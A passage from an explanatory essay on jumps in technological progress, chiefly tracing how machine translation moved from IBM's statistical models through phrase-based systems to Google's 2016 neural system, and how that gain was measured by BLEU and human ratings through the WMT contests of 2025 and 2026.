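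The Paris Gun was a German weapon of the First World War that could shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, far higher than anything people had sent up before. But they carried little explosive, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that armies could have built such a weapon earlier but had no reason to. If so, the jump came from a change in what the German army wanted, with little change in what was technically possible.

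An unusually ambitious project can also be useful. Othmar Ammann based his design for the George Washington Bridge on an unconfirmed theory that the deck of a long suspension bridge needs less stiffness for its length, because its own weight helps hold it steady. The main span was about 350 times as long as the deck was thick, when the usual ratio was about 60. The bridge connects New York with New Jersey, and in 2016 it carried more motor traffic than any other bridge in the world.

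Jumps of this kind should be rarer when many people are already trying to improve the same thing. While liners were competing for the Blue Riband, the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing had only one jump of at least ten years, a ten-year jump in 1884. After the huge jump of 1919, aircraft records included four jumps of between 19 and 25 years. Airlines seem to have cared less about setting records. The airliner that set the record for the fastest subsonic crossing in 1979 dated from 1965, and the attempt seems to have been largely unplanned. AI Impacts regards this as weak evidence that neglected measures jump more often. Ships and aircraft also differ in many other ways.

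In AI, a company or government could cause a similar jump by spending far more on one system than anyone had before. Some people expect this to bring an unusually large gain in ability, because they believe small differences in brain size explain large differences between species. AI Impacts replies that if more hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it and would gain little from a sudden increase, unless a new algorithm let them use hardware much more effectively. AI companies already compete to train larger general systems, so a jump from unusual spending is more likely in a narrow skill that few of them have tried to improve.

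## How neural networks replaced the older methods of machine translation

Machine translation changed around 2016 because researchers had a new method and because Google suddenly devoted many people and computers to it. Knowing how the old and new methods work helps in judging how much each cause mattered.

### From rules to statistics

The earliest translation programs used dictionaries and grammar rules that people had written. They worked badly because languages have almost as many exceptions as rules and many words have several meanings. *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a New York Times Magazine article (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), gives the example of a program that turns "minister of agriculture" into "priest of farming". In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding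 for the research then fell sharply.

The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested a statistical approach in 1949, but researchers soon dropped it. Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM revived it in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). They thought the approach had failed earlier mainly because computers were too weak and too little text existed in electronic form. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950. The Canadian parliament kept its proceedings in English and French, which gave IBM about three million pairs of matching sentences.

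IBM's system translated from French into English. It treated every English sentence as a possible translation of every French sentence and searched for the most probable one. In the notation of the group's longer paper of 1993, $f$ is the French sentence and $e$ is an English candidate. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each candidate:

$$P(e \mid f) = \frac{P(e)\,P(f \mid e)}{P(f)}$$

Since $P(f)$ is the same for all candidates, the system can ignore it and choose

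$$\hat e = \arg\max_e \; P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

$P(e)$, the *language model*, is the probability that somebody would write this English sentence. IBM estimated it by counting how often each word follows another in a large collection of English text. These counts capture a surprising amount about word order. When the researchers shuffled the words of 38 short sentences, a model that used the two previous words put 24 back in exactly the right order.

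$P(f \mid e)$, the *translation model*, is the probability that a translator who started from the English sentence would produce the French one. It depends on how many French words each English word produces, which words they are, and where they go. For example, IBM's program estimated that "not" produces two French words 76% of the time, and that a word it produces is "ne" 46% of the time and "pas" 47% of the time. When "not" becomes "ne" and "pas", it therefore contributes

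$$0.76 \times 0.46 \times 0.47 \approx 0.16$$

to the probability of the French sentence, before the model takes the positions of the words into account.

The language model scores how good the English is, so the right words in a muddled order get a low score. The translation model scores how well the English matches the French, and it gives a low score to a fluent sentence on the wrong subject.

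Nobody had marked which English words corresponded to which French ones, so the program began by treating all matches as equally likely. It used these probabilities to weight the possible ways of matching the words in each pair of sentences, calculated new probabilities from the weighted matches, and repeated the process many times. It calculated a 99% probability that "hear" is translated as "bravo", because English-speaking members of the Canadian parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!"

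IBM's early system was still poor. In a test with a vocabulary of only 1,000 English words, it produced a reasonable translation for 48% of 73 sentences. One weakness was that it could not map several English words to a single French one, so it had no good way to turn "to go" into "aller". Brown and colleagues planned to look for groups of words that belong together.

### How phrase-based systems worked

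Phrase-based systems translated short runs of words as units. These "phrases" did not have to make grammatical sense. *Statistical phrase-based translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) found that phrases of more than three words helped little, and that using only grammatical phrases made the results worse. Google Translate used phrase-based translation from its launch in 2006.

Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, a survey of the field, uses the sentence "history is a great teacher" as an example of translation into German. A phrase-based system would handle it roughly as follows:

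1. It cuts the sentence into phrases in many different ways. One way is "history", "is", "a great" and "teacher".
2. It looks up each phrase in a large table of translations, which a program has compiled from translated texts. For "a great", the table might offer "ein großer", "eine große" and "ein großes", because German articles and adjectives change with the gender of the noun.
3. It puts together German sentences from left to right, trying different translations and different orders, and drops the partial sentences with the lowest scores.
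4. It returns the complete sentence with the highest score.

The language model can help the system choose the right gender. The figures in this table are invented.

| Translation of "a great" | Score from the translation model | Chance that "Lehrer" (teacher) comes next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| eine große | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |
| ein großer | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| ein großes | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

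The translation model scores "eine große" slightly higher, but "ein großer" has a much higher overall score because "Lehrer" is masculine. The system returns "die Geschichte ist ein großer Lehrer", which is correct. If the English sentence had begun with "today", the system would also have had to change the word order, because the German verb would then come before "die Geschichte".

Later systems used many more scores than IBM's two. They took the logarithm of each score, multiplied it by a weight, and added the results. According to Stahlberg, engineers designed a very large number of these scores by hand.

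The language model could fix the gender in this example because the adjective is right next to the noun. But the model usually looked back only a few words, so it could not make distant parts of a sentence fit together. Lewis-Kraus writes that a phrase-based system retains no information about the previous phrase when it gets to the next one. This is a slight exaggeration, since the language model connects neighbouring phrases. In Google's announcement of its new system, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, Le and Schuster (2016) write more carefully that the old method translates phrases "largely independently".

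The old system's output often read like disconnected fragments. A professor in Tokyo translated the opening of a Hemingway story into Japanese and had Google translate it back into English. The last sentence of the old system's version began "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude". Hemingway had written that no one has explained what the leopard was seeking there.

### How neural translation works

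A neural system replaces the phrase table, the language model and the reordering with a single network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that Google launched. Its *encoder* reads the original sentence, and its *decoder* writes the translation.

The network represents each word as a list of about a thousand numbers. During training, words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. The encoder is *recurrent*, which means it goes through the sentence one word at a time and combines each word with a running summary of the words before it. The lowest layer of Google's encoder also reads the sentence backwards, so the numbers for each word can reflect what comes after it too. In "history is a great teacher", the numbers for "a" can carry information about "teacher".

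The decoder writes one word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary, based on the original sentence $X$ and the words it has already written. The probability of a whole translation $Y$, with words $y_1$ to $y_N$, is the product of these:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

To train the network, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the human translations in the training data more probable. Each word of the output can then depend on the entire original sentence and on the words the decoder has already written. In the example, the decoder can choose the masculine "ein" before writing "Lehrer" because the original contains "teacher".

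In early versions, the encoder had to squeeze the whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, which left too little room for long sentences. *Attention* solves this problem. The encoder keeps a separate list $\mathbf{x}_t$ for each of the $M$ words in the original, and at each step the decoder receives a weighted average of these lists. A small network gives each original word a score $s_t$ for how relevant it is to the next word of the translation. The weights $p_t$ and the average $\mathbf{a}$ are

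$$p_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp(s_k)} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{a} = \sum_{t=1}^{M} p_t\,\mathbf{x}_t$$

The weights are always positive and add up to one. Suppose that the decoder has written "die Geschichte" and is about to write "ist". With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

| Original word | Score $s_t$ | $\exp(s_t)$ | Weight $p_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| history | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |
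| is | 4 | 54.6 | 88% |
| a | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| great | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| teacher | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |

The average then consists almost entirely of the numbers for "is". The decoder calculates new scores for the next word, and most of the weight moves elsewhere. Stahlberg shows the weights that a real network produced for this sentence, and "is" gets a high weight at this step. As with IBM's program, nobody had specified which words corresponded.

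Rare words were another difficulty. A network can only choose from a fixed vocabulary, but there is no limit to the names, numbers and compound words it may have to translate. Google's system splits rarer words into *word pieces*. In the phrase "Jet makers feud over seat width", it splits "Jet" into "J" and "et", and "feud" into "fe" and "ud", and leaves the other words whole. Between 8,000 and 32,000 pieces are enough for a pair of languages. The two languages share one set of pieces, which makes it easier for the network to copy names.

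Neural systems also tended to leave out parts of the original text. Each extra word multiplies the probability of a translation by a number below one, so the most probable translation is often too short. Google's decoder corrects for length and lowers a translation's score if parts of the original received little attention.

### Preparation outside the public's view

Several parts of this system were almost twenty years old. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a type of recurrent network that could retain information over longer sequences. In the same year Kuldip Paliwal and Mike Schuster, who later led the work at Google, published a network that reads in both directions. Lewis-Kraus reports that other researchers hardly cited Schuster's paper for about 15 years. In the 1990s Schuster ran experiments on a machine as big as a conference room, which took weeks to train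 something that a desktop computer could train in under an hour by 2016.

For years, researchers used neural networks only to improve parts of statistical systems. Stahlberg cites work from 2006 that used them to re-rank possible translations and work from 2012 that used them to score phrases. These systems still assembled their output from fragments. A few researchers tried translating with a neural network alone, but their results were worse than those of phrase-based systems.

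Three papers published within about a week in September 2014 changed machine translation. Quoc Le and two colleagues at Google showed that an encoder and a decoder could translate without a phrase-based system. Academics in Canada and Germany wrote the other two, one of which introduced attention. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Google, thought at the time that practical translation would take at least five more years.

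Progress was faster than Kyunghyun Cho, a co-author of the paper on attention, expected. Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning Takes on Translation* quotes him about the 2015 Workshop on Machine Translation, where research groups compete on the same texts. He said that Google's translations were no better than those of any academic system there, which had never happened before. Cho was not neutral, because he had entered neural systems himself. But in the 2016 contest, among systems that used only the organisers' data, the University of Edinburgh's neural systems came first or joint first in most of the language directions they entered.

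The Chinese search company Baidu was also working on neural translation. It published a paper on the subject in July 2015 and another in June 2016, while Google was still preparing its launch. The system in the second paper was very similar to Google's, and its scores were roughly those that Google had reached in internal tests in February and March. Google's lead over Baidu was therefore probably no more than a few months, which fits Christiano's view that nobody gets far ahead in a crowded field.

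### Google's nine months

Soon after the 2014 papers, Schuster started turning Le's research into something Google could use. In autumn 2015 two engineers, Yonghui Wu and Zhifeng Chen, joined him. They needed two months just to reproduce Le's results with Google's new machine-learning software, and even Le could not always explain what he and his colleagues had done.

In February 2016 Jeff Dean, who led Google's neural network group, and his colleague Greg Corrado went to see Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate. They suggested replacing the old system, which hundreds of engineers had built over ten years. Hughes knew people had been trying for years to make neural translation work on a large scale, and he thought it might be possible in three years. Dean said they could do it by the end of the year.

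About a month later, Schuster's team compared the two systems directly, and the neural one was clearly better. In mid-March, Hughes stopped all work on the old system.

The team grew from three members to more than 30 by April, and eventually more than a hundred people worked on the project. In May, Hughes put someone in charge of each pair of languages. At any time, at least 20 people were running their own week-long experiments. Some of these went wrong for no obvious reason. For example, one model suddenly began to leave out every number in a sentence.

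According to Schuster, word pieces, the correction for length and the penalty for neglected words each improved the results by perhaps a few percentage points, but together they made a large difference. Google's engineers also borrowed a technique that adds each layer's input to its output. Networks with more than eight layers had worked very poorly without this technique, but it allowed the engineers to use eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder.

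In early September, Google switched 10% of its users to the new system for translations from Chinese to English, without telling them. On 27 September it announced that it was using the system for all translations in that direction, about 18 million a day. It launched the system for eight languages in November.

At a party in September, Hughes called the project a "step function forward". However, the March test had already shown a large gain, and the team spent much of the next eight months making the system fast and reliable enough to release.

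### What drove the change

Better translation required the new method, since Google's old system already had a huge amount of data and ten years of engineering behind it. But the 2014 version of the method was not enough. Le and Schuster write that early neural systems were about as accurate as phrase-based ones on public datasets of modest size. According to Wu and colleagues, they were often worse on the very large datasets used by the best services. Wu and colleagues attribute this to slow training, difficulty with rare words and a tendency to leave parts of sentences untranslated.

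Google had between 100 and 1,000 times as much training data for a pair of languages as the public datasets. The public set for English and French had 36 million pairs of sentences, so the same ratio would give Google several billion. This was a great advantage over universities, but it does not explain why Google's neural system overtook its own phrase-based one, which could use the same data. The team also had to clean the data, cutting about 97 million distinct "words" to around 160,000 by removing misspellings, emoticons and duplicates. Most of the training text was full sentences, but many users enter odd fragments, so the engineers had to adapt the training to what people type.

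Graphics processors made the research faster. Hughes asked Schuster whether they should request a thousand of them, Schuster suggested 2,000, and they had them ten days later. Wu and colleagues needed 96 such processors and about six days to train a basic model on the public English–French data, so 2,000 processors could train about 20 such models at once. Schuster said that his team ran "hundreds of experiments". Two hundred such training runs would take about 60 days on 2,000 processors, but more than three years on a single set of 96. The real experiments varied in size, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that Google fitted several years of trial and error into a few months by using more hardware at once.

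Google also needed to make the finished system run fast enough to use. In February, translating a ten-word sentence took ten seconds. The Translate team added artificial delays for a small share of users and found that users noticed when a translation took eight times as long as usual, but not when it took five times as long. Dean had already arranged for Google to design its own chips, called tensor processing units, because he had calculated that Google would need two or three times as many computers if everyone spoke to their Android phone for three minutes a day. The chips save time by calculating with less precise numbers, which hardly affects a neural network's output. They did not work with the translation system at first, and Wu spent two months with a hardware engineer finding out why.

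Chen was certain that the launch would have been impossible without these chips. Wu and colleagues measured how long the system took to translate 6,003 sentences on different hardware:

| Hardware | Total time | Average per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | 3,028 seconds | 0.50 seconds |
| Ordinary processors | 1,322 seconds | 0.22 seconds |
| Google's own chip | 384 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

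The chip was 3.4 times as fast as ordinary processors, with no loss of quality. For a service that translated 140 billion words a day, this saved a great many machines. But by then even ordinary processors averaged only 0.22 seconds per sentence. That average is not directly comparable with the earlier ten-second wait for a single sentence, because a computer can translate many sentences at the same time. Still, the size of the drop suggests that better software accounted for much of the speedup.

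Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, told Communications of the ACM that neural networks had advanced partly because "people started believing", as researchers shared their code and good results accumulated. Hughes, for example, was sceptical in February but decided in March to stop all work on the old system after a single convincing test.

Hughes had estimated three years and Hinton at least five, but the launch came about nine months after Hughes's estimate and a little over two years after Hinton's. Both men knew the field well and worked at Google. Dean's forecast was right, but he also had unusual influence over the outcome because he could assign engineers and reserve chips. Hughes had seen years of attempts produce little, and at the time of his estimate only three people were working on the new system. To predict the launch date, an outsider would have needed to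 know how many people and processors Google was about to add, and Google decided much of that only after the test in March.

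## How large the 2016 improvement in translation was, and whether the pace lasted

How much machine translation improved in 2016 depends on which systems one compares and how one scores them. Google's users received about ten years of progress at once, as measured by bilingual readers' ratings. But on the public test researchers shared, Google's new system scored barely higher than one Baidu had published three months earlier.

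### The gain for users

Google asked bilingual raters to score three translations of each sentence, shown side by side, from 0 to 6. One translation came from the old system, one from the new system and one from a person. Wu and colleagues define 2 as a translation that keeps some of the meaning but misses significant parts, 4 as one that keeps most of the meaning but may have grammar mistakes, and 6 as perfect.

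| Direction | Old system | New system | Human | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 0.54 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 0.36 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 0.56 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 0.32 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 0.30 | 83% |
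| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 0.57 | 60% |

The last column is Google's own figure. It divides the gain by the distance between the old system and the human translators. For English to Spanish this is

$$\frac{5.428 - 4.885}{5.504 - 4.885} = \frac{0.543}{0.619} \approx 0.88$$

which Google reports as 87%.

Google called these percentages a reduction in translation errors, although nobody had counted errors. The calculation treats the human translations as flawless, but raters gave them only 4.6 to 5.5 points out of 6. Measured against a perfect score, the new system closed 49% of the gap for English to Spanish and 25% for Chinese to English. The percentages can also be high where the old system was already close to the human translators, as in French to English, which had the second-highest percentage but the smallest rise in ratings.

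To convert the gain into years, one needs to know how fast the old system had been improving. Lewis-Kraus reports that in Google's first comparison, in March 2016, the average rating rose by 0.4. This was roughly as much as the old system had gained in its entire lifetime. Google Translate started in 2006, so its ratings had been rising by about 0.04 points a year. Users got the new system in November, about eight months after that comparison. The formula for the size of a jump then gives

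$$\frac{0.4}{0.04} - 0.7 \approx 9 \text{ years}$$

At that earlier pace, the gains in the table would have taken between 7 and 14 years. This is close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts counts as a substantial discontinuity, and far below the hundred years it counts as a large one.

This estimate is rough because the figure for the earlier pace comes from a single comparison that Google gave to a journalist. Progress had also slowed considerably in the four years before the change, so the jump was larger relative to the pace of those years.

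The raters judged 500 sentences for each pair of languages. If individual ratings typically differed from the average by about one point, chance would shift the difference between two such averages by only about 0.06, which can't explain even the smallest gain. The choice of sentences is a bigger problem. Google took them at random from Wikipedia and news websites and showed them in isolation. Wu and colleagues called them "relatively simplistic" and left difficult passages and longer texts for later work. They also observed that the raters, though fluent in both languages, did not always fully understand the sentences. The ratings are good evidence that the new system was better than the old one, but weak evidence that it was nearly as good as a professional translator.

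### Google's lead over other researchers

Researchers usually compared systems by their BLEU score, which a computer can calculate in seconds. It measures how many short runs of words in the machine translation also occur in a human translation of the same text:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of single words in the machine translation that also occur in the human one, $p_2$ is the share of two-word runs, and so on. $B$ is a penalty for translations that are too short.

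For example, the Tokyo professor translated a Hemingway passage into Japanese and back. Hemingway wrote, "No one has explained what the leopard was seeking at that altitude." The new system produced "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude." The table compares this with the old system's garbled version.

| Matches with Hemingway's sentence | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
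| Single words | 8 of 16 | 9 of 11 |
| Runs of two words | 4 of 15 | 5 of 10 |
| Runs of three words | 1 of 14 | 2 of 9 |
| Runs of four words | 0 of 13 | 0 of 8 |

The new version does better in the first three rows. But neither version shares a run of four words with the original, so each would score zero on its own. Researchers therefore add up the matches over a whole test set. Even then, BLEU penalises "wanted" in place of "was seeking" as much as a mistake.

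In March 2016 Google compared its old and new translation systems on English to French. Hughes, the head of Google Translate, had advised against this pair because he thought the old system was already so good at it that an improvement would not be obvious. The new system scored seven BLEU points higher. According to Lewis-Kraus, people in the field considered a gain of one point very good and two outstanding. Hughes said his team had not managed half as much in the previous four years.

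The picture is different on a public English–French test from 2014, which many research groups used. Wu and colleagues list these scores:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 |
| Early neural system, several models combined | 37.5 |
| Baidu, one model | 39.2 |
| Baidu, eight models combined | 40.4 |
| Google, one model | 38.95 |
| Google, eight models combined | 40.35 |
| Google, eight models combined and tuned for BLEU | 41.16 |

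A combined system merges the predictions of several separately trained networks. This improves the score but multiplies the computation, and Google used single models when it tested the system for its own service. Google's single model scored only about two points higher than the best phrase-based system and slightly lower than Baidu's.

Google's record BLEU score of 41.16 depended on extra training that rewarded the network directly for a high score. This training added 0.81 points, and without it Google and Baidu were practically level. Wu and colleagues had raters judge 500 of the test sentences to see whether it also improved the translations. The phrase-based system got 3.87, Google's combined models 4.46 without the extra training and 4.44 with it, and the human translations 4.82. Because the raters saw no improvement, Google left out the extra training when it tested the system for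 its translation service.

Google had a clearer lead on English to German. Its single model scored 24.6, about four points more than the best earlier results that Wu and colleagues list. Their list omits the University of Edinburgh's neural systems, which had done very well in that year's contest, so the real lead may have been smaller.

The seven-point and two-point gains come from different comparisons. In March, Google compared its new system with the company's existing product. In the public test, it was compared with the strongest phrase-based system from any research group. The new system also did better with Google's own training data, which was far larger than the public set. Finally, the tests used different sentences, and BLEU scores depend heavily on the text and the human translation used for comparison, so a point on one test may represent a larger or smaller improvement than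 a point on another.

A BLEU point does not correspond to a fixed gain in ratings. On the public test, Google's combined models scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based system and were rated 0.59 higher. On Google's own English–French sentences, an early version had gained seven BLEU points, but the finished system was rated only 0.36 higher.

BLEU is also an unreliable guide to practical value. A 2016 experiment found that each extra point saved translators 3–4% of the time they spent correcting output from phrase-based systems. At that rate, seven points would have saved about a quarter of their time. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, repeated the experiment with 13 neural systems and more than 30 professional translators and reviewers. Translators made fewer changes to the output of better systems,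 but BLEU did not reliably predict how long they took.

### Independent evidence

All the ratings above come from Google. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017) ran a smaller but more detailed comparison in *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation*. They trained a phrase-based and a neural system on the same 4.8 million pairs of English and Croatian sentences. Two annotators marked every wrong word in each system's translations of 100 news sentences.

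| Type of error | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, gender or case | 370 | 102 |
| Mistranslated | 289 | 197 |
| Wrong word order | 84 | 22 |
| Unintelligible | 46 | 0 |
| Left out | 35 | 49 |
| All words marked wrong | 1,010 | 469 |

The table adds up both annotators' marks and leaves out some types of error. The total fell by 54%. The phrase-based system got about one word in four wrong and the neural one about one in eight.

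The improvement was mostly in grammar. Croatian nouns and adjectives change their endings with number, gender and case, and the neural system had learned these endings without being given any information about grammar. An improved phrase-based system with built-in grammatical information had reduced errors by only 20%. Mistranslated words fell by about a third, but the neural system left out more of the text than before. An omission in a fluent sentence is harder to notice than a garbled sentence, so the improvement may have looked larger to casual users than it was.

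Both systems learned from the same translated sentences, and the phrase-based one also had extra Croatian text for its language model, so the neural system's advantage can't have come from more data. The experiment covered only one translation direction and 100 sentences, and the annotators agreed only moderately about where the errors were.

Neural systems overtook phrase-based ones over two or three of the yearly contests at the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2014 phrase-based systems were still the standard on the public English–French test. In 2016, as Klubička and colleagues report, neural systems competed in nine translation directions and were significantly better than phrase-based ones in eight. In the ninth, Russian to English, the best phrase-based system ranked higher, but not significantly. In 2017 the strongest Chinese-to-English entry was a neural system from the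 Chinese company Sogou. The change was nearly complete in research by the time the public saw it.

The service that people used therefore jumped ahead by about ten years of progress at its earlier rate. The best research systems also improved quickly, but in several steps and at several laboratories. Google's system scored only slightly better than Baidu's on the English–French test, and the raters noticed no improvement from the training that produced this gain.

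Research progress was still unusually fast. The raters put Google's combined models 0.59 points above the best phrase-based system of 2014. At 0.04 points a year, that gain would have taken about 15 years, but it took a little over two. Someone who read every paper would have seen a steep climb, which would have looked like a jump to anyone who checked the best research systems only in 2014 and late 2016.

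### The claim of human parity

In 2017 a group at Google replaced the recurrent network with the transformer, which processes all the words of a sentence at once and relies entirely on attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) reports 41.8 BLEU on the public English–French test and 28.4 on the English–German one. Google's best combined systems had scored 41.16 and 26.30 nine months earlier.

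In March 2018 Microsoft announced that a new system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. This is a weak standard, because a small or careless test is likely to miss a real difference.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined the claim with the data that Microsoft had released. They identified three problems:

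- Only half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences came from Chinese news. The other half were English news that translators had put into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the original Chinese sentences did have a more varied vocabulary.
- The raters were bilingual crowd workers, about whose skill in translation Microsoft gave few details. Earlier work had found that such raters are more forgiving of machine translation than professionals are.
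- The raters saw sentences in random order. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could not use the previous one to decide, for example, whether a sentence without a stated subject is about a man or a woman. Raters who never see the previous sentence cannot notice such a mistake.

Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology rank translations of 503 sentences, shown in their original order. The scores come from TrueSkill, a method for ranking players by who beats whom. A higher score means raters preferred a translation more consistently.

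| Sentences and raters | Human | Microsoft | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| Originally Chinese, professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| Originally Chinese, non-professionals | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |

Microsoft's system matched the human translators on sentences originally written in English, but the human translations were significantly better on sentences originally written in Chinese. The professional raters saw a larger difference than the non-professionals, whose preference for the human translations was not significant. Had only the non-professionals rated the translations, the system would have met Microsoft's definition of parity.

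There were only five raters, and even the two professionals often disagreed. But Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and again found that the human translations were better on text originally written in Chinese. They also describe a study by Läubli and colleagues (2018) in which raters preferred the human translations more strongly when judging whole documents instead of single sentences.

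The critics showed that Microsoft had not reached parity, but their results also make it unlikely that progress stopped after the first neural systems. The raters very consistently ranked Google Translate last, although its Chinese-to-English service had been neural since September 2016. Microsoft's system scored much closer to the human translators than to Google Translate. TrueSkill scores don't measure quality in equal units, so the gap between the two systems can't be converted into years of progress.

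### Large language models and harder tests

Large language models have since overtaken systems built only for translation. By the WMT contest of 2024, the tests had become too easy for the best systems. Annotators mark the errors in each translation and give it a score from 0 to 100. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100. The top systems made almost no errors from English to Spanish. In 2016, Google's raters had already scored its Spanish translations within 0.08 points of the human ones, but only on simple, isolated sentences.

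The organisers responded by making the 2025 test harder. They chose more difficult material, and systems had to translate whole documents. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), their report on the contest, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The contest had 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and people judged the translations for half of the pairs.

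Dranch, who co-wrote the findings and works in the translation industry, summarises the human judgements in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025). Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 had the most wins, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Dedicated engines, including Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, scored below large language models on every task. Lingohub, a company that sells translation software, puts Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged.

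The contest can't show whether this second change of method was another jump. Wins show which systems were better but not by how much, and scores on a harder test can't be compared with those of earlier years. Automatic scores don't solve the problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that the organisers' provisional automatic ranking might favour systems that produce many candidate translations and use an automatic score to choose among them. Google met the same weakness in 2016, when it trained its network to increase BLEU and the raters saw no benefit.

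For 2026, WMT added less widely used languages. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) lists up to 20 language pairs, including English to Kazakh, Northern Sámi, and two small languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. Systems also receive instructions on how to translate each text, and WMT has people judge all of them.

In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere measured how much harder the 2026 test set is than the 2024 set by comparing how many errors people found in the same strong system's translations of each. For widely used languages, the 2024 set was "nearly solved", while the 2026 set was much harder. Software texts were the easiest part of the new set. The comparison is not exact, because the two evaluations took place in different months with slightly different annotators. But since the system was the same, most of the difference must come from the texts.

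A system can therefore make almost no errors on one year's test and many on another's. "Nearly solved" also applies only to languages with plenty of training text, which Ladin and Northern Sámi lack.

Specialised writing remains difficult for dedicated translation engines even in well-supported languages. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, tested how DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation translated abstracts about language technology from English into French. Hughes had thought translation between this pair was already too good to show an improvement in 2016. In one abstract, eTranslation made four errors in complicated noun phrases alone, three of them major, meaning that they affected comprehension or readability. Quality differed significantly between the three engines, particularly in specialist terms and fluency. The study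 did not include large language models, so the best systems available now may do better.

### A single step or a faster pace

Translation appears to have kept improving faster than its old pace after 2016. Chinese to English is the best direction to check, because it had the most room left to improve among the directions into English. Google's new system was still 0.373 points below the human translators. At the old pace of 0.04 points a year, closing this gap would have taken more than nine years, until about the end of 2025. Microsoft's system came close to human translations of news only a year and a half after Google's launch, although it was tested on different sentences and with different raters.

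Results on the public test also suggest that progress sped up. Google's old system had gained less than 3.5 BLEU points in four years, or under 0.9 a year. The transformer gained 2.1 points over Google's best combined system in nine months when translating from English to German. The unit isn't the same on both tests, but the difference in pace is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

For at least two years after the 2016 jump, translation also improved faster than it had before. This fits Grace's observation that jumps tend to come with changes in the growth rate. The pace probably rose because the field had switched to neural systems, which were new and had obvious weaknesses to fix, whereas Google had already been refining phrase-based ones for ten years.

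Whether the faster pace lasted beyond 2018 is much less certain. Ratings for common languages and ordinary news could not keep rising by 0.4 points at a time. In 2016, Google's system scored less than 0.1 points below the human translators from English to Spanish, so matching them would have produced almost no further gain. Flat scores on such a test would reflect the test's upper limit as much as the pace of research. The harder tests of 2025 and 2026 leave room for improvement, but there are no scores from 2016 to compare with. Settling the question would require running the systems of 2016, 2018 and 2026 on the same difficult documents and having professional translators judge all the results.

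## Jumps and smooth progress in other fields of AI

Neural networks replaced older methods in several fields besides translation, so those fields can show whether translation was typical. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reviewed six kinds of algorithm, including chess and Go programs, and found mostly small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years, though Go stopped fitting this pattern two years after the review. Better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware.

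### Image recognition

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which each program made five guesses about every picture and failed on a picture if none was right. The best program failed on 28.2% of pictures in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) give the winning accuracy in 2011 as 74%, an error rate of about 26%. In 2012 AlexNet failed on 16.4%.

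On a straight line through the first two contests, AlexNet was ahead by

$$\frac{26 - 16.4}{28.2 - 26} - 1 \approx 3.4 \text{ years}$$

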